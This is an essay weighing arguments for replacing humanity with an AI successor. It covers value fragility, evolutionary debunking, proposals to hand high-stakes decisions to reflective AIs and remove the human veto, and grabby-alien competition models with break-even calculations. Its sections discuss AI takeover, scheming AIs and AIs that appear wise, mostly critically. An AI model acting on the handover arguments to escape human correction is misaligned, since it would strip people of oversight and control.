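Barnett objected that many kinds of mind might come to share the values he cares about, because the wish to create good experiences is fairly simple. He added that so few humans are total utilitarians that it would not be hard for an AI to match us. The commenter answered that the humans who do care about everyone's welfare seem to do so partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that an AI without these feelings would be less likely to develop the same concern.

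The model's conclusion holds for random draws, but training on human text is not random. How closely it resembles a random draw is an empirical question about AI systems, and neither side had much evidence. The commenter also noticed that Barnett's arguments can often support the opposite conclusion. For example, human attachment to wild places stands in the way of filling the planet with happy minds. An AI might lack that attachment, but it might just as easily lack the human wish for anyone to be happy.

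### Fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that value is fragile. He thinks we value many separate things, and that a future lacking just one of them could be worth almost nothing. In his best-known example, a civilisation that kept all our other values but never got bored might find the best experience and replay it for ever.

*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of its list of qualities, and argues that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future. It adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few qualities, we might want to be its friends. This makes the claim less bleak than it first sounds, because a successor might need only a few of the right qualities to be worth having.

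One reader replied that competition would preserve boredom, because minds in a changing world have to keep learning, and a mind happy to repeat itself would lose to one that kept learning. This seems right while the competition lasts. But the successor people worry about most is one that has already beaten every rival, and it would not face that pressure.

The fragility argument also applies to humans. If pursuing slightly different values with enormous power leads to a worthless future, then small differences between humans should be dangerous too. A devout monk and a hedonistic nightclub owner differ a great deal, and each might find the other's perfect universe empty. Anyone who uses fragility to reject artificial successors therefore has to explain why human values would still lead to a good future when pursued so powerfully, or accept that no single person should have that much power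 either.

### What Soares expects from misaligned AI

In 2022, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk and shares much of Yudkowsky's view, gave rough odds for several futures. In one, humans never build superintelligence and no outside force interferes with them. The table shows his odds as percentages.

| Outcome | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the future's potential value | 10 | 14% |
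| Less than that, but lives far better than today's | 50 | 68% |
| Lives at least as good as a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Much conscious life, no worse than an empty universe | 5 | 7% |
| Little or no conscious life, no worse than an empty universe | 5 | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |

Soares is quite hopeful about humans left to themselves. He expects an aligned superintelligence to do far better, and a misaligned one to do far worse, filling the universe with tiny identical structures that matter to nobody. He thinks a randomly chosen alien species would do much worse than unaided humans but much better than a misaligned superintelligence.

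His main reason concerns how minds get their goals. Human kindness came from a particular history, in which our ancestors depended on people outside their families and were not clever enough to calculate whether each favour would benefit them. Developers train AIs to be good at tasks, which puts much less pressure on them to become kind. He also doubts that misaligned AIs would be conscious.

Soares hopes for friends with silicon minds and for descendants whose goals would baffle him, and he thinks the best future would look alien to us. But he does not think this makes him neutral between all values. Tolerance of other kinds of mind is itself something humans care about, and a paperclip maximiser has none, so a tolerant person can still prefer one future to another.

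He describes his numbers as off the cuff, so they should be treated as rough guesses. Barnett and Soares mostly disagree about whether an AI that learns human concepts will also come to care about what those concepts describe. Con artists understand trust very well without caring about it. That example doesn't settle the question, because children learn most of what they care about by picking up the concepts of the people around them.

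### Descendants we would dislike

The economist Robin Hanson points out that our ancestors would have disliked many of our values, and he thinks we should expect to dislike many of our descendants' values, whether those descendants are biological or artificial. He argues that anyone who accepts this in their great-grandchildren needs a reason to find it intolerable in machines.

Barnett similarly told his critics that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so utilitarians have no guarantee that humans will still care about total welfare 500 years from now. The commenter with the lottery model replied that he would worry about a future generation that found glory only in war and thought it had a duty to enslave its enemies. But he expects to have more in common with future humans than with an AI, because he shares far more background with them.

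Readers of Christiano's post argued about how far this goes. One thought his descendants' values in a million years would seem at least as ridiculous to him as making paperclips. Another replied that a caveman would be horrified that we don't hunt or live in caves, because he would conclude that we must be starving and homeless. But once the caveman understood shops and houses, this reader argued, he would realise we had found better ways to get what he wanted. The first reader answered that the gap between us and a caveman is tiny compared with the gap between us and an uploaded or redesigned mind.

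I find the caveman example helpful mainly as a test of whether a change of values is an improvement. We could explain our lives to him step by step, and he could come to approve of much about them. The Bristol merchant could have followed the arguments for abolition. If no one alive today could come to approve of a future, however patiently its defenders explained it, that is some evidence that the change was not an improvement by our standards.

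Values can also change for reasons unrelated to explanation. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that, without a strong effort to prevent it, the values that last will be those that spread best, which may be neither ours nor correct. For example, a belief that makes people have eight children and never question their parents could spread widely.

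Hanson is right that disliking a change does not show that it is bad. The merchant was wrong to oppose abolition, but that does not make every later objection a mistake. For example, we would be right to object if our descendants brought slavery back.

### Values that evolution gave us

We have a more general reason to distrust our present values, which Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

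In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. We have our values because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why values selected in this way should match the moral truth. Some philosophers apply the argument to all our moral beliefs. Others apply it only to particular ones, such as the belief that our own species matters more, which François Jaquet traces to our tribal instincts. If he is right, the preference for humanity that Bernard Williams defended loses some of its support.

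The argument undermines our values without supporting a successor's. It may also weaken the case for replacement, since the belief that pleasure is good has an evolutionary history too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that concern for everyone's welfare avoids this problem, because evolution would have favoured selfishness. That would help the total view. But a utilitarian still has to say what welfare is, and evolution strongly shaped our ideas about that.

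Turning to reflection does not avoid the difficulty. Dale and Saad point out that people who reflected carefully might well want to take debunking arguments into account, so the result of their reflection would depend on how good those arguments are. Philosophers disagree sharply about this. An AI could also apply debunking arguments too widely. If it rejected our contempt for animals because tribal instincts explain it, it might also reject our devotion to friends and family, which the same instincts explain.

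Dale and Saad therefore want AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little. Responding wrongly to one of these arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. If an AI changes too little, people can fix the mistake later, as long as they can still correct the AI. This is sensible advice when the alternative might be extinction. But if the merchant had followed it in 1750, he would have waited to change his values, and the people on his ships would have suffered as a result.

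To put this caution into practice, Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. One could start by training three copies of a language model to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Testers would show them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad is only a product of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against is enough to prevent the killing. Dale and Saad admit that the design, which suits decisions where doing nothing is safe, would be much less useful where inaction is dangerous, such as when driving on a motorway.

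### Whether reflection leads to one place

Judging by reflection would be much easier if everyone who reflected ended up with the same values. Yudkowsky has proposed guiding a superintelligence by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. One defender of the idea predicts that it would give the same answers whether it started from his brain or from everyone's, because he would want to take other people's wishes into account, and the universe has so many resources that his selfish desires would soon be satisfied. That may be true of him, but a man who wanted everyone to worship him would be harder to satisfy.

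The philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 series *Better Futures* makes the stakes of disagreement look very high. As Bentham's Bulldog summarises it, a large share of the future's expected value lies in a narrow set of worlds that are close to the best. If so, we could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose nearly all of the future's potential value by getting one hard moral question wrong.

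In population ethics, for example, filling space with lives barely worth living could be a great achievement on the total view and a terrible loss on a critical-level view. Two thoughtful people could therefore each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste or worse. Philosophers who have spent their careers on this question still disagree, which is some evidence that reflection does not bring people to agreement quickly, but weaker evidence about whether they would agree after another thousand years of thought.

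A commenter on Barnett's post expected thoughtful humans to largely converge on his broadly utilitarian views, and expected AIs to agree with him much less. He may be right about the AIs, but people with very different views also expect others to agree with them after reflection.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even if everyone in a human civilisation learned what is best and agreed on it, they could still ignore it. He observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do.

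### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

In an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that we should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. He thinks these AIs should study moral philosophy and change their minds when the arguments are good, rather than lock in the values of the 21st century. They should pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. If nothing is, they should look for a compromise between the moral views humans would hold after ideal reflection. In Dan Faggella's terms, he favours a worthy successor.

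He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, because they can be designed for virtue and people were not. They could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with crises that leave no time for group deliberation. He guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world with no moral guidance, which he expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of that. On these figures, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the best world's value.

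He would hand over only to AIs that meet six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming.
2. They are good at philosophy and want to find the moral truth.
3. They remain willing to revise their values.
4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they take on, and far more intelligent than us before they take on most of them.
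6. They have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is also the hardest to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and he thinks the AIs should sometimes hold moral views that people don't. But an AI might disagree with us because it is wiser or because its training went wrong, and it could be hard to tell which from the outside. Christiano feared AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy. An AI that is very good at seeming wise would be at least as dangerous, because in this case we would be looking for a reason to obey it.

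The compromise is also less neutral than it sounds. In his illustration, half the seats in an imaginary parliament go to the total view, 30 per cent to a person-affecting view and 20 per cent to critical-level views. Suppose the parliament had to vote on the earlier case, in which someone kills 8 billion people and replaces them with 8 billion who are one unit happier. Delegates for the total view would vote in favour. If the critical level is 5, all the other delegates would vote against, and the vote would be tied. No seats go to a view that includes a right not to be killed. A real compromise would include more views and some bargaining, but whoever allots the seats could decide whether the killing goes ahead.

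Bentham's Bulldog considers the complaint that handing over power would disenfranchise humanity. He replies that nearly all future beings will probably be digital, so a human government would disenfranchise far more beings. This reply is strong if we are going to create those beings anyway, but otherwise it is only a reason to be careful about creating them. He also notes that we already hand power to elected representatives, though voters can remove representatives who disappoint them.

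He offers a dilemma to people who fear that the AIs' conclusions would be alien. Either we lock in our present values, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on every later society, or we let values drift, in which case they will become alien whatever we do. Since drift is coming anyway, he would rather have careful thought guide it. But people can lock in a few values and leave the rest open, as many constitutions do. A ban on slavery, for example, does not commit anyone to the other values of the people who passed it. He accepts something like this for the region around Earth, where humans could keep control while AIs decide what happens to the distant stars.

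Bentham's Bulldog rejects a permanent human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. We know Carlsen is better because he wins, and both players agree on what counts as winning. Ethics has no such agreed standard. If an AI advised us to replace humanity, we would have no agreed way to tell from the outcome whether it had been right, and people who had given up their veto could do nothing if they thought it was wrong. Bentham's Bulldog sees some of this danger, because he would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process, but if humans could take back control whenever they disagreed, they would still have a veto.

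## Testing the argument from competition with other civilisations

The calculations so far have assumed that other stars are unoccupied until someone from Earth arrives. If other civilisations are expanding too, they will take whatever we leave, which gives advocates of replacement a new argument. Suppose those civilisations have terrible values and a successor could claim far more space than humans could. The universe might then go better with the successor in charge, even if the successor is somewhat worse than us, because less space would go to civilisations that are worse still.

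A shopkeeper could reason the same way about a chain that she believes is buying up her street of ten shops. She is a kinder employer than her nephew, but she could stop the chain from buying only three of the shops, while he could stop it from buying six. If the chain treats its staff badly enough, handing him the business may be better for the people who work on the street. Before she does, she should find out whether the chain is really buying the shops, whether it is a worse employer than he is, and whether she could keep six shops herself by taking his advice.

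### Hanson's grabby civilisations

The economist Robin Hanson has modelled these rivals. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly in every direction, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps civilisations like ours from arising there. Such a civilisation lasts until another grabby one displaces it.

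The model tries to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps", such as the origin of life, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing them all in time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times likelier to produce advanced life. (Cancer follows a similar rule. It typically takes six or seven rare mutations in one cell, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of us develop it.)

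About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing a deadline. They argue that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and that after this nobody can arise and see an empty sky, so everyone who sees one must come early.

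The model has only three unknowns:

1. The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. The plausible range is 3 to 12, with 6 in the middle.
2. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date, on the assumption that we are a typical example of a civilisation that might become grabby.
3. The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow civilisations would look enormous to us, usually much larger than the full moon. But if they travel at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, a civilisation like ours is more likely to see none than to see one, because any that were near enough to see would probably have arrived already and kept it from arising. Allowing for somewhat lower speeds too, Hanson and colleagues estimate that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

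On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens when two civilisations meet. The two sides might fight or keep a peaceful border. An advocate of replacement can therefore use the model to argue that rivals exist, but not that they are cruel or that a successor would do better against them than we would.

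### How weak the evidence is

Nobody has observed a grabby civilisation. The case for them rests on when humanity appeared in the history of the universe, a theory about evolution, and the absence of any visible sign of them. Hanson and colleagues call their own model "plausibly over-simplified".

The theory about evolution may be wrong. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative with no hard steps. On this account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of the earlier stages that led to them. Each stage became possible when the environment changed, and humans came late in the planet's habitable life because conditions suited them only then. The paper doesn't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If its alternative is right, Hanson's puzzle loses its main support,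 but that wouldn't mean we are alone, because life like ours would also be more likely on other planets.

Even people who accept hard steps disagree about what follows from them. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook finds that the answer depends mostly on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. Suppose someone flips a coin, builds one room if it lands heads or a hundred identical rooms if it lands tails, and puts one person in each. You wake up in a room. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who might have existed, which makes tails about 99 per cent likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked only from the people who do exist. All of them would wake up in a room like yours however the coin landed, so tails stays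 at 50 per cent.

Cook uses both assumptions to estimate the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, starting from three different views of how many hard steps life must pass. The table gives the results.

| Rule for reasoning from our existence | Few hard steps | Middle view | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, among civilisations like ours | 64% | 85% | 92% |
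| Self-sampling, among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the rule in the middle row, which in his own model makes grabby neighbours unlikely. He suspects that they estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, but then found us early by comparing us with all advanced life. Hanson defends the argument in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, so the dispute is still open. Cook's own result is also fragile, because self-sampling would favour grabby neighbours if we were certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life.

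The expected number of alien civilisations can also be high even if there is a good chance that there are none. For example, a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 civilisations and a 50 per cent chance of none gives an average of 500. Anders Sandberg makes a similar point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a summary of his work with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler. They found that once we account for how little we know about each step towards intelligent life, an empty universe is quite likely, so it is no paradox that we see no sign of aliens.

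We may not be able to learn much about expansion from the empty sky either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against loud civilisations that use the power of whole galaxies, but does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues also allow for alien territory that looks only subtly different from the rest of space, and concede that we then couldn't use the empty sky to estimate how fast it grows.

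Careful people could therefore put the chance of rival civilisations at 10 per cent or at 99.9 per cent, and support either figure with a serious calculation. Neither estimate is a good enough reason to replace humanity.

### What the 84 per cent figure means

Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) considers two hypotheses about rival civilisations, assuming they exist. The first is that they will claim most of the resources we could have had, whether or not we go into space. The second is that our civilisation would create about as much value per unit of resources as theirs would. If both are true, preventing human extinction does little for the far future, and longtermists should concentrate on how well a civilisation from Earth would use its share.

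In a later part of the same series, Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. His conservative estimate is 64 per cent. The 84 per cent figure is an average that depends on a controversial decision theory, not the probability that aliens will take our place.

A large enough universe will contain exact copies of you, facing the same choice on planets just like this one. According to evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about what they will do, so you should choose as if you were choosing for all of them. There are more copies of you if civilisations are common, so your choice matters more if they are. Suppose you think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the universe is crowded, but a crowded universe would contain 1,000 times as many copies of you as a sparse one. Multiplying each probability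 by the relative number of copies gives the crowded universe a weight of 100 and the sparse one 0.9, so you should act almost as if the universe were crowded, even though you think it probably isn't.

Riché also accounts for each copy controlling less when there are more neighbours, which lowers the estimate. But if you consider only what your choice will cause, and ignore the copies, his 84 per cent figure no longer applies. He then puts the upper limit at 50 per cent on one model of how common civilisations are and at 1 per cent on another. He concludes that in this case the first hypothesis is mostly false.

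The figure is rough in other ways. Riché obtained it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, and it assumes that we want to maximise total welfare. It would be higher if it included the possibility that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth after us, and lower if it included the possibility that resources decay before anyone else arrives.

His other hypothesis, that civilisations are about equally good, would weaken the competition argument. If humans, the successor and the rivals all create the same value with the same resources, the total is the same whoever controls them. Replacement would then gain nothing in space, and it would still harm existing people.

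### Why a valueless successor could be worse than none

The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* compares a pandemic that kills everyone with a rogue AI that does the same. After the pandemic, aliens may eventually settle our part of space and do something worthwhile with it, but the AI would probably keep the space for itself. In the post's example, each civilisation has about 100 galaxies to itself and can also reach its neighbours' galaxies, so a neighbour could use our 100 after the pandemic but not after the AI takeover.

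A commenter quantifies this using estimates by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Finnveden calculated that if we did not expand, other civilisations would eventually reach about 70 per cent of the space we could have reached first, and the other 30 per cent would stay empty. Like Riché's figure, this estimate relies on giving extra weight to the possibility that the universe is crowded.

Let our share of space be worth 1 if humans use it well. Suppose aliens would use it just as well, and the AI would do nothing of value with it:

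- If humans die out and leave no successor, aliens take 70 per cent of the space. The loss is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
- If the AI takes over, it keeps all the space. The loss is 1.

Preventing the AI takeover is then about three times as good as preventing extinction (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3). The commenter points out that this assumes whoever gets to a region first can hold it. The ratio also depends on the values assigned to each outcome. If aliens are only half as good as us, the loss from extinction is 0.65 and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If aliens are as good as us but the AI fills its space with suffering worth minus 1, the loss from the takeover is 2 and the ratio rises to nearly 7.

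Another commenter doubted that every AI disaster would produce an AI that expands into space. That doubt seems right, and the argument doesn't apply to an AI that destroys us and then stops working. But advocates of replacement usually promise a successor that will spread through space, and the argument does apply to such a successor.

The earlier calculations gave a score of zero both to a future with no successor and to one with a valueless successor. If other civilisations are competing for space, the valueless successor is worse, because it can exclude neighbours who would have done some good. Careless replacement therefore looks worse in a crowded universe than in an empty one, unless the neighbours are bad. For this reason, Riché suggests, as a precaution, giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. People could remove this preference later if the AI turned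 out to be trustworthy and still accepted correction.

The same calculation can also support replacement. Suppose the aliens would fill their 70 per cent with suffering, for a total value of minus 0.7. Extinction then means a loss of 1.7, while takeover by a valueless AI still means a loss of 1. The takeover is less bad because the AI keeps the aliens out.

### How good the successor has to be

We can turn this into a test. Let *f* be the share of the contested space that someone would hold, and *v* the value they create per unit of space. The small letters *s*, *h* and *r* stand for the successor, humans and rivals. If rivals take everything that the civilisation from Earth does not, replacement has the better result when:

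fₛ × vₛ + (1 − fₛ) × vᵣ > fₕ × vₕ + (1 − fₕ) × vᵣ

The left side is the value of the successor's space plus the value of what it leaves to rivals. The right side is the same sum for humans. Rearranging gives the lowest value at which the successor breaks even:

vₛ = vᵣ + (fₕ ÷ fₛ) × (vₕ − vᵣ)

Suppose, as with the shops, that humans would hold 30 per cent of the space and the successor would hold 60 per cent, with rivals holding the rest in each case. Replacing humans with the successor then breaks even if the successor's value per unit of space is halfway between ours and the rivals'.

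| Value of rivals' space (vᵣ) | The successor's space must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 (as good as ours) | 1 |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 0.75 |
| 0 (worthless) | 0.5 |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 0 |

If the rivals are as good as us, keeping them out adds no value, so the successor has to be better than we are. If the rivals' space would be worthless, the successor only has to be slightly more than half as good as us. If the rivals are as bad as we are good, almost any successor that does more good than harm will pass. If they are worse still, at minus 2 on a scale where our value is 1, the break-even value is minus 0.5. A successor could then pass the test while causing more suffering than happiness, as long as its value was above minus 0.5.

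Winning more space does not help if the successor would use it worse than the rivals would. Suppose all the available space would be worth 1 if humans used it, 0.5 if the rivals did, and nothing if the successor did. Suppose also that humans would win 30% of the space and the successor would win 60%. With humans, the total value would be 0.65, with 0.3 from their share and 0.35 from the rivals' share. With the successor, the total would be 0.2, all from the rivals' share, so more than two thirds of the value would be lost even though the successor won twice as much space.

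The test compares only what happens in space. A successor that passes may still have to kill eight billion people to take over, and anyone who thinks those people have a right not to be killed will want a better reason than a favourable score. For the argument to get even that far, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals exist and will contest the same space.
2. Their values are worse than ours, and worse than the successor's.
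3. The successor would hold much more space than humans could.
4. No milder change would achieve the same thing.

The break-even value depends heavily on the chance that there are no rivals. If we are alone, humans and the successor can each take all the space, so the successor has to be worth at least 1. If terrible rivals, worth minus 1, are certain to exist, the break-even value is 0. It rises to about 0.63 if the chance that they exist is 50 per cent, and to about 0.94 if the chance is 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of terrible rivals is therefore hardly any reason to accept a successor worse than ourselves.

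### Whether the neighbours would be worse

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Riché quotes, give a reason to prefer colonisers who descend from us. The preferences we would have after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants, including posthuman ones, are more likely to share them than a civilisation with a different origin is.

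This supports valuing rivals less than humans, but it doesn't strengthen the case for every successor. A posthuman civilisation that grew out of ours would share much of our culture. A machine designed above all to win territory might share less of it than aliens who evolved in families and had to learn to live together. Nate Soares expects a random alien species to do much better than a misaligned superintelligence. If he is right, the argument fails for misaligned superintelligence, which is the kind of successor its opponents fear.

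Riché also quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilisation. He suggests that if another species had taken our place on Earth, bonobos might have been kinder than us, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have been much less kind. But he adds that minds modelled on ours might suffer in more of the ways we recognise and care about.

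Anthony DiGiovanni replies that arguments like these are unlikely to be robust, because we have seen only one species that might colonise space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, animals, but they have also built factory farms and committed genocide. William MacAskill thinks it would be reasonable to expect alien civilisations to be about as valuable as ours, and to give a 90 per cent chance that they would settle the same stars. Ord told him he thought it more likely that nobody else is within our reach.

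With so little evidence, a fair range for the rivals' value would run at least from minus 1 to 1. That range covers every row of the table, so the successor might have to be better than us or only better than nothing.

### How much more space a successor could win

It is not obvious that superintelligent machines would reach the stars sooner than humans, though advocates may think it is. Humans losing power would not in itself make spacecraft faster, and humans who kept control could build fast spacecraft too, perhaps with the help of machines that advised them without ruling them.

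A hypothetical race to claim space shows how hard it would be to double our share. Suppose we and our rivals set out at the same time, travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and each keep whatever we reach first. The border will lie halfway between us. If a successor travelled in our place at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the border would be about 53 per cent of the way to our rivals. To hold twice the volume, the successor would need a border about 26 per cent further away in every direction, at 63 per cent of the way, which would require travelling at an impossible 1.36 times the speed of light.

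The successor's advantage is much larger if humans would expand slowly. If we expanded at only 40 per cent of the speed of light, our border would be a third of the way to the rivals. A successor that matched the rivals' 80 per cent would hold more than three times our volume. But the obvious remedy would be to build faster ships.

Leaving early matters even less. If the nearest rivals are 200 million years away, the short end of Hanson and colleagues' range, taking 1,000 years to choose a successor carefully would use only 1/200,000 of that time, so competition with them gives little reason to rush.

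Humans might also choose not to expand, because they prefer to stay at home or want to leave other worlds alone. A successor could then hold far more territory than we would. But advocates of replacement would be disagreeing with us about what to do with space, and they would have to explain why that choice is not ours to make. If their concern is that other civilisations would be terrible neighbours, they could try warning people before replacing everyone.

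### Defence and war

These calculations assume that the first civilisation to arrive can hold its territory. If so, a civilisation needs speed and good defences, and gains nothing by being more aggressive than its neighbours. Sandberg has suggested that defenders might be able to destroy everything they hold before an attacker can take it, which would remove the reason to attack. Torres has argued that civilisations may attack anyway because they fear their neighbours will attack first.

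If attackers have the advantage, a tougher successor could be much more useful. The formula still works if *f* is the chance of winning everything instead of a share of space. Suppose humans have a 30 per cent chance of winning, the successor has a 60 per cent chance, and the rivals' victory would be worthless. A successor worth 0.5 per unit, compared with 1 for humans, would then have the same expected value as humans, 0.3.

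But if the successor's war destroyed a fifth of the resources and humans could have avoided war, the successor's score would fall to 0.24. A successor bred for conflict may also start wars that humans would not have fought. Cook models a winner-takes-all fight between civilisations. He finds that if such a fight is likely enough, someone who wants to maximise total welfare should act as if there were no grabby neighbours, because their choices would do more good if there were none. People who expect a cosmic war therefore have less reason to plan around rivals than they might think.

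### What expansion selects for

Riché also quotes Jim Buhler, who asks whether we have good reason to think our corner of the universe would be better under human control than under alien control. Buhler has argued that expansion selects for certain values, because civilisations that want to expand and let nothing slow them down end up with more of the universe than those content to stay at home. The rivals we meet would then be an unrepresentative sample, since the less gentle civilisations could hold most of the territory even if most civilisations were gentle.

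Buhler worries that this process could select against concern about suffering, since a civilisation that cares about suffering may hesitate to expand or refuse cruel methods that would help it grow. This would lower our estimate of the rivals' value and so strengthen the competition argument. But a patient and kind civilisation could expand first and build good lives later, so the selection might be weak. The same pressure would also act on a successor that people had chosen for its ability to expand.

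Bostrom describes how this could go wrong in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines uploaded minds that can copy themselves and buy mental skills as standard modules. A mind that can hire an excellent arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic. If hiring modules is more efficient for every skill, competition may leave highly productive networks of modules in which no one is conscious. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but have no time for play, humour or art, because those who spend their resources on fun lose out to those who only work and multiply.

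Consciousness can disappear without anyone deciding that it is worthless, because a small difference in copying rates is enough. If equal numbers of conscious and unconscious workers exist at the start, and the unconscious ones make 1 per cent more copies of themselves in each round, they will outnumber the conscious ones by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 rounds.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It could change the rules of the competition, for example by taxing those who only multiply and protecting those who live well. It could not impose those rules on aliens, but if they are at least 200 million years away, it would have plenty of time to prepare. Immediately giving up what makes life worthwhile would make little sense, since the preparation is meant to protect it.

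A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose we can choose how competitive to make the civilisation that leaves Earth, from 0 (humans as they are) to 1 (a pure competitor). As competitiveness increases from 0 to 1, the civilisation's share of space rises steadily from 30 to 60 per cent and its value per unit falls steadily from 1 to 0. The table shows the total value, including the rivals' share.

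| Competitiveness | Share of space | Value per unit | Total if rivals' space is worth 0 | Total if rivals' space is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.325 |
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

If the space rivals occupy is worthless, every step towards competitiveness makes the outcome worse. If it is as bad as ours is good, a moderate change helps a little, and the pure competitor does no better than humans. The numbers are invented, and a successor both kinder and faster than us would easily beat all these options. But that successor would be worth considering even without rivals. The competition argument is supposed to justify accepting a worse successor, and in this example it justifies at most becoming somewhat more competitive ourselves.

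### Dealing with neighbours

Civilisations that meet might also trade. Suppose a neighbour runs painful experiments on conscious minds because it finds the results useful and doesn't care about the pain. We might pay it a small amount to use an anaesthetic, which would be only a minor inconvenience to it. This would improve the neighbour's part of the universe without our taking any of it.

In the test, a deal like this raises the value of the rivals' space. If that value rose from minus 1 to 0, the value a successor that won 60 per cent of the space would have to exceed would rise from 0 to 0.5. The case for handing over to a successor who is better at fighting therefore weakens as we get better at bargaining. Cook includes trade in a simple model where each civilisation can give up some resources and receive more or less value in return. When very good bargains are common, even people who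 care about average welfare should act as if they had neighbours, though they would otherwise act as if they were alone.

Not every neighbour would deal with us honestly, and one that wanted suffering for its own sake might offer no terms we could accept. Trade also requires both sides to be able to enforce their agreements across enormous distances. A successor might be better at this than humans, since it could perhaps show others its source code and prove that it would keep its word. But humans could have machines negotiate for them and keep the right to accept or refuse the terms.

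A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that we can cooperate even with civilisations we will never meet. If distant strangers reason as we do, our decision to leave room for people with other values is evidence that they will leave room for people with ours. This argument relies on the same link between choices as Riché's 84 per cent figure. Anyone who uses that link to argue that the universe is crowded and that we must therefore take as much of it as we can also has to consider what would follow if everyone else reasoned that way.

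## Comparing replacement with sharing, waiting and a successor held in reserve

Even if a successor would do better than humans on their own, that is not enough to justify replacement, because other choices may be better than both. In the earlier invented example, the successor's future scored 1.3 and the human one 0.8, but a future in which both shared the stars scored 1.5. People could also wait until they know more about the successor, or build it and switch it on only if humanity is dying out anyway.

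### Setting aside one part in a million

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers building an AI that works out what is morally right and then does it. If morality required maximizing pleasure, the AI might turn everything within reach into machinery that produces pleasant experiences. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would rather keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes Bostrom's estimate that this would still leave the AI a hundred billion galaxies.

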